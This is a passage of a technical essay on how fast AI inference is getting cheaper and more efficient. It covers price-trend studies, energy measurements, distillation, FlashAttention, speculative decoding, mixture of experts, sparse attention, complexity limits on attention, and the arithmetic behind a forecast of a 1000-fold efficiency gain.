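ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

Here s is the share of questions a model gets right and t is the time in years. The coefficient β₂ describes how the price changes over time at a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main analysis includes only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

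They then tried to remove two other influences on price: changes in profit margins and cheaper hardware. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the GPU time. Changes in profit margins should therefore have little effect on the price trend for open-weight models. They divided that trend by a factor of 1.43 per year to remove the effect of cheaper hardware.

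| Benchmark | All frontier models | Open-weight only | Open-weight, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The figures are yearly reductions in price, with 90% intervals in brackets. On GPQA Diamond, the total splits into factors of 3.2 for algorithms, 1.43 for hardware and about 1.15 for competition. On the mathematics test, the algorithm and hardware factors are nearly the same as on GPQA Diamond, but the competition factor is 2.5. "Algorithms" covers anything besides hardware and competition that reduces the cost of GPU time per answer, including better training data, smaller models and higher utilization.

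The hardware factor that Gundlach and colleagues use doesn't match its source. They assume that the cost of computation falls 30% a year, which gives 1/0.7 = 1.43, but the Epoch AI estimate they cite is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the result to about 3.5, and using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% would lower it to 3.1, so the choice has little effect on the result.

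The restriction to frontier models matters far more. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware progress alone should have produced. On the mathematics test, the rate was 1.9-fold a year after removing the effect of hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed or other abilities. That is plausible, but a sample that includes a new model only if it beats its predecessors at something is bound to show more progress than a sample of typical models. The threefold rate is best read as the improvement available to a buyer who always switches to the best offer.

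The rate also depends on how hard the task is. For the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year across open and closed models, while for the lowest range it fell only 1.7-fold.

With these qualifications, the result supports Chen and colleagues' claim that algorithmic gains rival hardware gains, this time for running models. A factor of about 3 a year is well above 1.43, although the low ends of the intervals are close to it. Much of the saving probably extends to energy, because an answer that takes less time on the same chip also uses less electricity.

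### Why other price estimates are so different

Some published figures for the fall in prices are far higher. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI reported in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For each score, they found the cheapest model that had reached it by each date and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price. GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. On the fitted line, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year.

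The 900-fold rate comes from GPT-4o's score on the same test and depends on four models released within seven months. Cottier and colleagues were unsure whether the fastest declines would last. Their prices are also per token, so a model that costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens per answer appears cheaper, although each answer costs five times as much.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, updated the work for Epoch AI, measuring cost per question instead of per token. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, the cost of achieving a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold reduction. The cost falls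 fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at an annual rate of 75-fold, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competition and better technology bring the price down.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found much slower declines in a far broader sample of 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Statistical agencies usually follow the price of the same product over time. By that method, AI prices hardly fell in 2025 and 2026, because companies tend to release a better model instead of cutting the price of an old one. Zhu then estimated each model's quality from benchmark scores and measured how prices changed at constant quality.

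| Measure | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| Per token at a fixed score, cheapest model (Cottier and colleagues) | 9–900× |
| Per question at a fixed score, cheapest model (Roodman and Bye) | 13× |
| Per benchmark at a fixed score, frontier models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5–12× |
| The same, open-weight models with hardware removed | about 3× |
| Per token at constant quality, all posted prices (Zhu) | 2.1× |
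| Per token for the same model (Zhu) | 1.1× |
| Per completed task (Zhu) | no clear fall |

The higher figures follow the best offer on the market and the lower ones follow typical prices, which explains part of the gap. Training on benchmark questions may explain more of it. When Zhu left out benchmarks that had probably leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly price trend shifted by a factor of 1.6 (0.49 on a natural logarithmic scale). A company can also lower its prices without reducing computation by selling at a loss.

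### Measurements of energy

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured energy directly, found that hardware contributed more to accuracy per joule (5.9-fold) than models did (3.1-fold). Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1-fold gain as similar to their own result, but the two results agree less closely than they appear to. The 3.1-fold gain covers two years, or about 1.8-fold a year, and it counts additional correct answers, whereas their price estimate holds the score fixed.

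Google published the best-known measurement from a commercial service in 2025. It covered text prompts to the Gemini assistant and included the energy used by idle machines and cooling as well as by the AI chips. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, down from 33 times as much a year earlier. Google attributed a factor of 23 to changes in the models and 1.4 to higher utilization. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that an independent estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o was similar, at less than the energy a lightbulb uses in five minutes.

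A 23-fold gain from models in one year is far larger than the threefold gain inferred from prices, but Google did not hold ability fixed. If it moved most simple questions to a smaller model, the whole saving would count as a model improvement, even if the answers got worse. The median also barely reflects the most demanding uses. If one prompt in ten starts long reasoning that uses a hundred times the usual energy, the median hardly changes, but the average rises about elevenfold. Google's figures therefore show how quickly a company can reduce the energy used by everyday prompts, but they are poor evidence of how fast algorithms improve at a fixed task.

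### Distillation

A small model can now do work that recently required a large one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that distillation is the main reason for the threefold yearly gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study. A typical version works as follows:

1. Developers train a large model, the teacher.
2. They give it many questions and record its answers, often with the reasoning that led to them.
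3. They discard answers that fail a check, such as programs that don't run.
4. They train a smaller model, the student, to predict the recorded answers token by token.
5. They offer the student to users.

If the developers have access to the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from those as well. For each position in the text, training then minimizes

−Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

where pₖ is the probability the teacher gives to token k and qₖ the student's. Ordinary text contains only the one token that came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the alternatives were, so each position teaches the student more. Developers can also train a model on conclusions that the teacher reached after long reasoning, so that the student needs fewer tokens to reach them.

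Byrnes's explanation shows how prices could fall steadily without a steady supply of new architectures. As the largest models improve, so do the smaller models trained on their outputs, and a model of fixed size reaches scores that used to require a much larger one. Prices have fallen faster for difficult questions, which fits this explanation because those are the questions on which a small model has most to learn from a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues mention both distillation and mixture of experts as possible causes of that pattern. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, so Byrnes's argument is plausible but untested.

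Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives two reasons why the decline in cost might slow. Models below a certain size probably cannot handle varied, many-step tasks, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to real work.

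### Counting the teacher

Measures of cost per answer also leave out the teacher's training. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion parameters trains on 4 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then generates 100 billion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters, which takes 4 × 10²² FLOP. Training the student on those tokens plus 1 trillion ordinary ones takes about 7 × 10²² FLOP. Generating a token then takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP with the student and 4 × 10¹¹ with the teacher, so the student looks 20 times as efficient.

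The next table spreads all the training over the tokens that users receive, and compares serving the student with serving the teacher.

| Tokens served | Student, FLOP per token | Teacher, FLOP per token | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 8.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.7× |
| 100 trillion | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 6.5× |
| 1,000 trillion | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10¹¹ | 16× |

As with other synthetic text, the saving from distillation depends on how much people use the student and how many students share the teacher. The saving is also larger if the teacher itself serves some users. But if distillation produces most of the fall in prices, that fall depends on ever larger training runs at the frontier and would probably slow if those runs stopped growing.

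A small model trained on extra text can also match a larger one without a teacher, using more compute in training and less per answer. In DeepMind's 2022 formula, a model with 5 billion parameters and 320 billion training tokens has the same loss as one with half the parameters and about 2.4 times the tokens. The smaller model takes about 20% more compute to train and half as much to run. Training compute then rises quickly, to about three times the original if the model's size is halved again. Tadepalli cites a broader estimate that reducing inference compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

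The trade-off between training and inference compute also applies to models that reason at length. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that, among models using the same number of tokens per answer, those with more training compute score higher. A developer can therefore reach a given score with fewer tokens per answer by using more training compute.

### More tokens per task

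Models that reason at length use many more tokens per task, and so do agents, which work through many steps, reading files and running programs along the way. The total energy can therefore rise even as each token takes less:

energy per task = tokens per task × energy per token

Epoch AI's token counts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, show how much the first factor can vary. Two OpenAI models each solved roughly 27% of the problems, but o4-mini at a high reasoning setting wrote about 43 million tokens, while GPT-5.2 at a low setting wrote about 5 million. At the 0.25 joules per token of the earlier example, 5 million tokens take 0.35 kilowatt-hours. If a new chip or model cut the energy per token to a third but the test took 43 million tokens, it would use 1.0 kilowatt-hours, almost three times as much.

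The wordier model actually came first, in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 followed in December. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.2 does the same work for about a third of the price, but it uses so many fewer tokens that each one must have cost roughly three times as much, which makes the newer model look worse when measured per token. A target in energy per token could therefore favor the less efficient model, whichever came first.

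Epoch AI presented these counts in reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that reasoning models impose a lasting cost because their gains come largely from longer outputs, which each user has to pay for again. Epoch AI agrees about the longer outputs but says the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

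However, people do not keep using AI for a fixed set of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model at any given time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved roughly half as fast at a constant price, so about half of the progress was associated with paying more per answer. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Some models cost thousands of dollars to test on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

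Long outputs can also raise the energy needed per token, because the cache grows with the text. In the earlier example, a text of 32,768 tokens needs a cache of about 4.3 gigabytes. If the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, only 13 such texts fit beside the parameters, instead of the 64 short ones. Each token then needs about 1.7 joules, seven times as much as before. Hybrid models with smaller caches would reduce this increase.

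Agents add more work because they return to the same text at every step. An agent that takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each ends with a text of 100,000 tokens. If the server processed the whole text again at every step, it would read 2.55 million tokens in total. Servers avoid most of that work by keeping the cache between steps, and providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for tokens they have already processed. Even at that discount, Gundlach and colleagues found that these tokens made up a significant part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified.

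## Doing less computation versus running it faster

Chen and colleagues rest their case for algorithmic research on the difference between needing less computation and running the same computation faster. They expect future savings to come from, among other things, modular architectures, long-term memory and sparsity, and they want these to change what chip designers aim for. Spelled out, their argument has four steps:

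1. An AI system becomes more efficient either by performing the same computation more cheaply or by needing less of it.
2. Cheaper execution has a ceiling.
3. Reducing the computation has no comparable ceiling.
4. A very large gain therefore has to come mainly from reducing the computation.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes defends the second step by arguing that utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number needs at least one bit. At the 5–20% utilization that Chen and colleagues report, perfect software could make a chip 5 to 20 times as fast. Going from 4-bit to 1-bit numbers would reduce storage by a factor of 4. Together, these gains are at most 80-fold on a given chip.

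A new chip sets a new maximum speed, but it also undoes some of the programmers' work. Byrnes describes a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of communication delays, and then works back up to 60%. The company could call this recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but its utilization is the same as before, and an outside observer would see only that it had more chips.

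### FlashAttention

FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention with less memory traffic. An ordinary program calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes the table of scores to the GPU's main memory, and reads it back to turn the scores into weights and average the values. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the table for one attention head has 16.8 million entries and takes up 34 megabytes at 16 bits per entry.

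Tri Dao and colleagues, who published FlashAttention in 2022, avoided storing this table. Their program loads keys and values into the chip's small, fast memory one block at a time. For each query it keeps the highest score so far (m), a sum of exponentials (ℓ) and a weighted sum of values (o). A new block with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ changes them to

m′ = max(m, maxⱼ sⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′)

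o′ = e^(m − m′) × o + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′) × vⱼ

Subtracting the highest score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the number format. When a block contains a new highest score, the factor e^(m − m′) rescales the earlier sums to use that score instead. After the last block, o/ℓ equals the output of ordinary attention, apart from rounding.

In training, FlashAttention also recalculates the scores on the backward pass instead of storing them, so it does more arithmetic than ordinary attention. On a GPT-2 model, Dao and colleagues measured 75.2 billion operations instead of 66.6 billion, an increase of 13%. But traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, which made FlashAttention almost six times as fast. A study that counts only FLOP would record this as a loss of efficiency.

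The gain for a whole training run is smaller. Byrnes puts it at up to threefold in some set-ups, and counts FlashAttention among the improvements that have a ceiling. FlashAttention is already close to that ceiling, since its third version, from 2024, reached about 75% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed. No later program could be more than about a third faster on that chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips then doubled the speed of matrix multiplication per processor core but not that of exponentials, which attention also needs, so programmers had to reorganize the calculation again. FlashAttention-4, from 2026, reaches about 71% of the new peak.

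### Speculative decoding

When a chip generates text for a few users, its arithmetic circuits are largely idle. Speculative decoding, which researchers at Google and DeepMind developed separately in 2022 and 2023, uses them to check guesses:

1. A small draft model generates k tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all k tokens in a single pass and calculates its own probabilities at each position.
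3. The program accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p is the large model's probability and q the draft model's.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q).
5. If it accepts all k tokens, it draws one more from the large model's probabilities, which the same pass has already produced.

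The text has the same distribution as if the large model had generated it alone. A token x enters the text through acceptance with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)), and through replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). These probabilities add up to p(x), the large model's probability for x.

If the program accepts each drafted token with probability α, one pass of the large model yields on average

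(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and k = 4, that is 3.4 tokens. If the draft model is a twentieth of the large model's size, its four passes take about a fifth as long as one pass of the large model, so generation is 2.8 times as fast. The Google researchers measured speedups of 2 to 3 times. But the large model processes five tokens to produce 3.4, and with the draft model included, each token takes about 1.5 times as many operations as before.

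DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model released at the end of 2024, has an extra layer that drafts one additional token. Its developers report that the model accepts 85–90% of these tokens and generates text 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives a speedup of 1.85 to 1.9 times, not counting the extra layer's own running time.

Longer drafts help only up to a point, because at 80% acceptance even an unlimited draft yields at most five tokens per pass on average. The method also depends on unused arithmetic capacity. On the chip in the earlier examples, the arithmetic for about 300 tokens takes as long as reading the parameters once, so a server that handles hundreds of short texts at a time has little capacity left to check guesses.

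### Mixture of experts

FlashAttention and speculative decoding leave the model's predictions as they were. Mixture of experts changes the model so that it has less to compute for each token. It replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that chooses among them. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert i has a vector eᵢ, and the router calculates

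sᵢ = σ(eᵢ·x)

for a token with vector x. The layer runs only the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. A router can easily send most tokens to a few favourites, which leaves the chips that hold the other experts idle. DeepSeek counters this by adding a small bonus to the scores of experts that have received too few tokens. The bonus affects which experts the router selects but not the weights of their outputs.

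DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them, or one eighteenth, for each token. Of its 61 layers, 58 each have 256 experts to choose from and one more that processes every token. The selected experts and the permanent one account for about 23 billion of the 37 billion active parameters. The other 14 billion are in attention, the three layers without experts, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Even if the model used no expert parameters, the number of active parameters would fall only by a factor of 2.6.

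### Why an eighteenth of the parameters is not an 18-fold gain

The factor of 18 compares DeepSeek-V3 with a dense model of the same total size, which uses all 671 billion parameters for every token and would predict text better. A compute-equivalent gain compares it with a dense model of equal quality instead. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model with P active parameters is as good as a dense model with mP parameters trained on the same D tokens. Training takes 6PD operations for the mixture-of-experts model and 6mPD for the dense model, so the gain is m. If the gain were twofold, DeepSeek-V3 would match a dense model with 74 billion parameters.

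An idle parameter is worth less than an active one for two reasons. First, each selectable expert learns from only one in 32 tokens (8/256), and different experts have to learn some of the same things. Second, storing more parameters doesn't increase the amount of processing the model does on each token. A 2024 study led by Samy Jelassi found that adding experts improves a model's memorization of facts much more than its reasoning.

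Measured gains vary with the baseline. Sanderson and colleagues collected three of the comparisons below. The second row comes from the Google team that built the Switch Transformer, an early large mixture-of-experts model.

| Mixture-of-experts model | Dense baseline | Total ÷ active parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer, 7 billion parameters | Same operations per token | about 35 | 7× |
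| Switch Transformer, 7 billion parameters | Larger model, 3.5 times the operations per token | about 35 | 2.5× |
| DeepSeekMoE, 16 billion parameters | Llama 2 7B | about 6 | 2.5× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1-405B | 18 | 11× |

The sevenfold gain falls to 2.5-fold when the baseline is a larger dense model, because the small baseline was a slow way to reach that quality. The 11-fold figure is a ratio of GPU hours, 30.84 million to 2.788 million. It includes the effects of every other difference between the two models, such as training data and DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic. Sanderson and colleagues regard it as less reliable than the Switch figure.

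The two better-controlled comparisons agree fairly well with the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature. After a commenter pointed to refinements in DeepSeek-V3's design, Byrnes suggested a gain of perhaps threefold for that model. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters that matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, a sevenfold gain. The company was testing its own design, but the result suggests that twofold is too low for recent, sparser models.

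Counts of active parameters also leave out memory and communication. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters need 671 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H100s. The experts are spread over many chips, and tokens must be sent between them. DeepSeek found that in training this communication would take about as long as the computation, so it scheduled the two to run at the same time.

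In inference, if B tokens choose their experts independently, the share of experts that at least one token needs is

1 − (1 − 8/256)^B

The chips read 3% of the experts for one token and 87% for 64. With 64 users, they therefore do an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a dense 671-billion-parameter model would need, but still read almost nine tenths as many parameters. Operators run such models on large groups of chips with thousands of tokens per step, so that each expert processes many tokens each time a chip reads it.

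### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. The original version, from 2019, used a fixed pattern of about √n of the n tokens. A model using it matched one with more than twice as many parameters and took less than half as long per training step. Sanderson and colleagues convert these results to a 4.8-fold gain.

DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention (2025) chooses which tokens to attend to based on their content. It summarizes each block of text, compares the query with the summaries, and attends in full to the best-matching blocks and the most recent tokens. It ran the forward pass 9 times as fast as full attention and the backward pass 6 times as fast. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7-fold from these figures.

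That estimate is too high for a whole model. DeepSeek measured the speedups on the attention step alone, for texts of 64,000 tokens. In a transformer layer of width 4,096 trained on texts of that length, attention accounts for about 57% of the arithmetic, so a sevenfold speedup of attention makes the layer about twice as fast. On texts of 4,096 tokens, the same speedup makes the layer only 7% faster.

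DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, has an "indexer" that scores every earlier token. Full attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1/64 of a 131,072-token text. The arithmetic falls by less than 64-fold because the indexer still compares every pair of tokens. The model's published dimensions imply that, per pair in each layer, the indexer needs about 8,000 multiply-adds and full attention about 139,000. The saving is therefore about 13-fold at 131,072 tokens and at most 17-fold at any length. DeepSeek reported benchmark scores similar to the previous version's and cut its prices by more than half.

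Reading less of the text can also make a model worse. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that, for texts of about 32,000 tokens, extra compute improved performance more when used for denser attention than for a larger model with sparser attention.

### Can attention avoid comparing every pair?

The indexer reduces the work per pair but not the number of pairs, so its work still grows quadratically. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved a sharp threshold for when attention algorithms can avoid this growth if the vectors' dimension grows with the logarithm of n. If all entries of the queries and keys stay well below √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention closely in almost linear time. If they may be as large as about √(log n), no algorithm can do so in time n^(2−ε) for any ε > 0, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

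In 2024, Alman and Hantao Yu extended this kind of limit from attention to tasks, such as finding the most similar pair in a large set of documents. A transformer can solve this problem, but under a similar hypothesis, no model that runs in less than quadratic time can, including state-space models.

SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes every clause in a list true. A clause is a set of variables or their negations joined by "or", and in k-SAT each clause has at most k of them. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

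A problem called Orthogonal Vectors links satisfiability to attention. The reduction splits the n variables into two halves and lists all N = 2^(n/2) assignments for each half. Each assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment makes the clause true and 1 otherwise. A vector a from the first list and a vector b from the second are orthogonal (a·b = 0) exactly when the two half-assignments together satisfy every clause. An algorithm that finds an orthogonal pair in N^1.9 steps would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n).

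Attention can find such a pair. Swapping the zeros and ones in b gives a vector b̄. Then a·b̄ equals the number of ones in a, minus a·b, so a has an orthogonal partner exactly when its largest product with any b̄ equals its number of ones. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows how to find all these maxima with one attention calculation. The queries are the vectors a multiplied by a number β, and the vectors b̄ are both the keys and the values. The product of a with its attention output is a weighted average of its products with the keys, and it falls short of the largest one by at most (ln N)/β. If β is greater than 2 ln N, the shortfall is less than one half, so rounding gives the exact maximum. A much faster algorithm for attention would therefore give a much faster algorithm for satisfiability.

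### After the refutations of October 2026

SETH is false, though it survived the first of that month's refutations, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). That paper refuted the hypotheses that finding three numbers that sum to zero takes about n² steps and that finding all shortest paths in a network takes about n³. Its algorithm, which an Anthropic model discovered, speeds up all the classic problems the paper lists except Orthogonal Vectors and satisfiability with clauses of any length.

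Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so the algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, it also refutes SETH, which is a stronger claim. A fast algorithm for attention would no longer contradict anything known about k-SAT.

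Huang and Chen note that the limits on attention still hold under the hypothesis that Orthogonal Vectors takes nearly quadratic time, because they follow directly from it. A fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would solve satisfiability quickly, but nobody knows how to turn a fast algorithm for k-SAT into one for Orthogonal Vectors. The best known algorithms for Orthogonal Vectors approach n² steps as the vectors get longer.

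There is now less reason to believe the hypothesis, though. SETH no longer supports it, and in November *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another assumption, which had implied that Orthogonal Vectors is hard for vectors of moderate length. One related assumption has not been refuted, because the new algorithms do not settle satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length, as *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out. The reduction above works for such clauses too. That paper's replacement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis is too weak to help here, because it rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, far fewer than the 2^(0.95n) that fast attention would yield.

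Recent results also show the risk of relying on such hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many researchers had regarded the triangle-finding problem behind their result as one of the most reliably hard in the field. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues for lower bounds that need no hypothesis and studies Orthogonal Vectors in circuits with a fixed number of layers. A surprising algorithm for another problem cannot overturn a bound of that kind, but the bound does not apply to computers in general.

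### Worst cases and real text

Even if the bounds on attention hold, they are weak evidence about the savings available on ordinary text. They limit how the number of steps grows, not the constant factor, so the 13-fold saving in DeepSeek-V3.2 is compatible with quadratic growth. They also apply only to programs that must handle every possible input, including vectors built from difficult logical formulas. In real text, a few thousand earlier tokens are apparently enough for most predictions, and a program can get the next token right without closely approximating every attention output. The document problem is closer to practice, but a program that sometimes misses the most similar pair may still be useful.

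Growth rates can be just as misleading in the other direction. Huang and Chen give an algorithm that computes attention in less than quadratic time for vectors of any fixed length d. For n tokens it takes about

n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1))

steps, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. The exponent is 1 for vectors of two or three numbers and 4/3 for four or five. For 128, a common length in language models, it is 1.97. At 131,072 tokens, the difference between n^1.97 and n² is a factor of about 1.4, and the algorithm's extra steps would almost certainly outweigh it. The algorithm for 3-SAT is a more extreme case. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that methods of this type bring no gain for general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

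The bounds also cover only attention. In the layer of width 4,096, the weight matrices account for 86% of the arithmetic for a token with 4,096 tokens before it. Nobody has proved how many of those operations a model needs for a given level of ability. The third step of the argument, that reducing computation has no comparable ceiling, is therefore an open question for most of the work a language model does on short texts. Each individual method does have a ceiling, because it can remove only the part of the computation it applies to.

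### The hardware lottery

This argument depends on the necessary computation and the speed of running it being separate. Sara Hooker challenged this in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the available chips and software, and that researchers then mistake its success for proof that it is the better idea. Neural networks are one of her examples. The main methods for training them existed by the 1980s, but they had little success at scale until researchers began to run them on GPUs, chips originally developed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same with two ordinary processors and four GPUs.

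For Mamba-2 and some of the methods above, the hardware helped determine which computation the designers removed. Mamba-2 restricts its update to suit tensor cores. Native Sparse Attention selects whole blocks of tokens partly because GPUs read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data. Mixture of experts saves little on a single small chip and a great deal on a large group of chips with fast connections.

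Programmers also do the reverse, changing a model to keep the chip busy. Byrnes notes that the original transformer's memory needs made long texts impractical, because the chip would have spent almost all its time waiting. In 2019 a new design let all attention heads share one set of keys and values, which made the cache much smaller but the model worse. Later designs, including the compressed cache in DeepSeek-V3, recovered most of the lost quality. Much of the benefit of these model changes comes from higher utilization.

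Hooker's objection does not account for every algorithmic gain. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations when they compared transformers with LSTMs, so the transformer's better use of GPUs could not have directly raised its measured efficiency. It may have helped indirectly, because researchers spend years tuning the designs that run well and neglect the others.

The lottery also affects how a research agency should follow the advice to study necessary computation. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations may still lose to attention on today's GPUs, which designers have optimized for attention, if it reads memory in an irregular pattern. Chip designers have little reason to support such an algorithm until it outperforms attention. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem, writing that "today's algorithms are designed around yesterday's systems". They propose developing algorithms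 and chips together and shortening the design cycle, which now takes years for chips and months for models.

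## What a 1000-fold gain would require

Chen and colleagues forecast that AI will become 100 times as efficient within five years, with "high confidence", and 1000 times within six to ten years, with "moderate confidence". They also suggest where the gain could come from:

1000 = 10 (algorithms and models) × 20 (silicon) × 5 (systems)

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms and models supply a third of this gain, silicon 43% and systems 23%. That fits poorly with their chapter on algorithms, where they argue that a 1000-fold gain depends on research into which computation is necessary. Without the tenfold gain from algorithms and models, the total would be only 100-fold, but chips and systems supply the other two thirds. The tenfold gain also includes "model optimization", which presumably covers routine methods such as quantization, so even less has to come from new kinds of algorithm.

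The split may also explain why the same paper has a separate milestone of more than 100-fold in end-to-end energy efficiency. Chen and colleagues expect that gain to come mainly from placing memory closer to computation and from managing whole fleets of machines better. These roughly match the silicon and systems factors, which multiply to 100 (20 × 5). If this explanation is right, the 100-fold target covers how efficiently machines compute, and the 1000-fold target adds better models. Chen and colleagues do not make this connection.

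### From targets to yearly rates

If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, a 1000-fold gain takes

t = ln(1000) / ln(r)

years. Ten years requires r = 2.0 and twenty years requires 1.41. A 100-fold gain in five years requires 2.5, so Chen and colleagues are more confident of the forecast that needs the faster pace. If efficiency had risen exactly 100-fold after five years, it would then have to rise tenfold in a single year to reach 1000-fold in six, or 1.6-fold a year to get there in ten.

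The twenty-year rate is almost the same as the current growth in chips' speed per watt at fixed precision, which is about 1.4-fold a year. The Department of Energy's original twenty-year goal would therefore require little more than a continuation of that trend. But the trend may not last twenty years. At 1.4-fold a year, conventional chips would reach the central estimate of their physical limit, 207 times the H100's efficiency, about 16 years after the H100. The remaining gain would have to come from lower precision, unconventional chips or algorithms.

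Over ten years, the same trend yields a 29-fold gain. To reach 1000-fold, algorithms, data and systems would have to supply the remaining factor of 35, or 1.43-fold a year. Chen and colleagues' own split requires yearly gains of 1.35-fold from silicon (slightly below the trend), 1.17-fold from systems and 1.26-fold from algorithms. The algorithmic rate is close to the slowest researchers have measured. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) found a gain of 1.24-fold a year for model recipes alone, and most other estimates are well above that.

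The next table applies the formula to four measured rates of algorithmic progress, two of which include gains from better data. The last two columns add a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to 1000×, algorithms alone | Years to 1000×, with chips | Gain in ten years, with chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | Model recipes, small models (Patel and Han) | 32 | 12.5 | 250× |
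| 1.57× | Recipes and data, small models (Patel and Han) | 15 | 8.8 | 2,600× |
| 2.1× | LSTMs to modern transformers (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9.3 | 6.4 | 48,000× |
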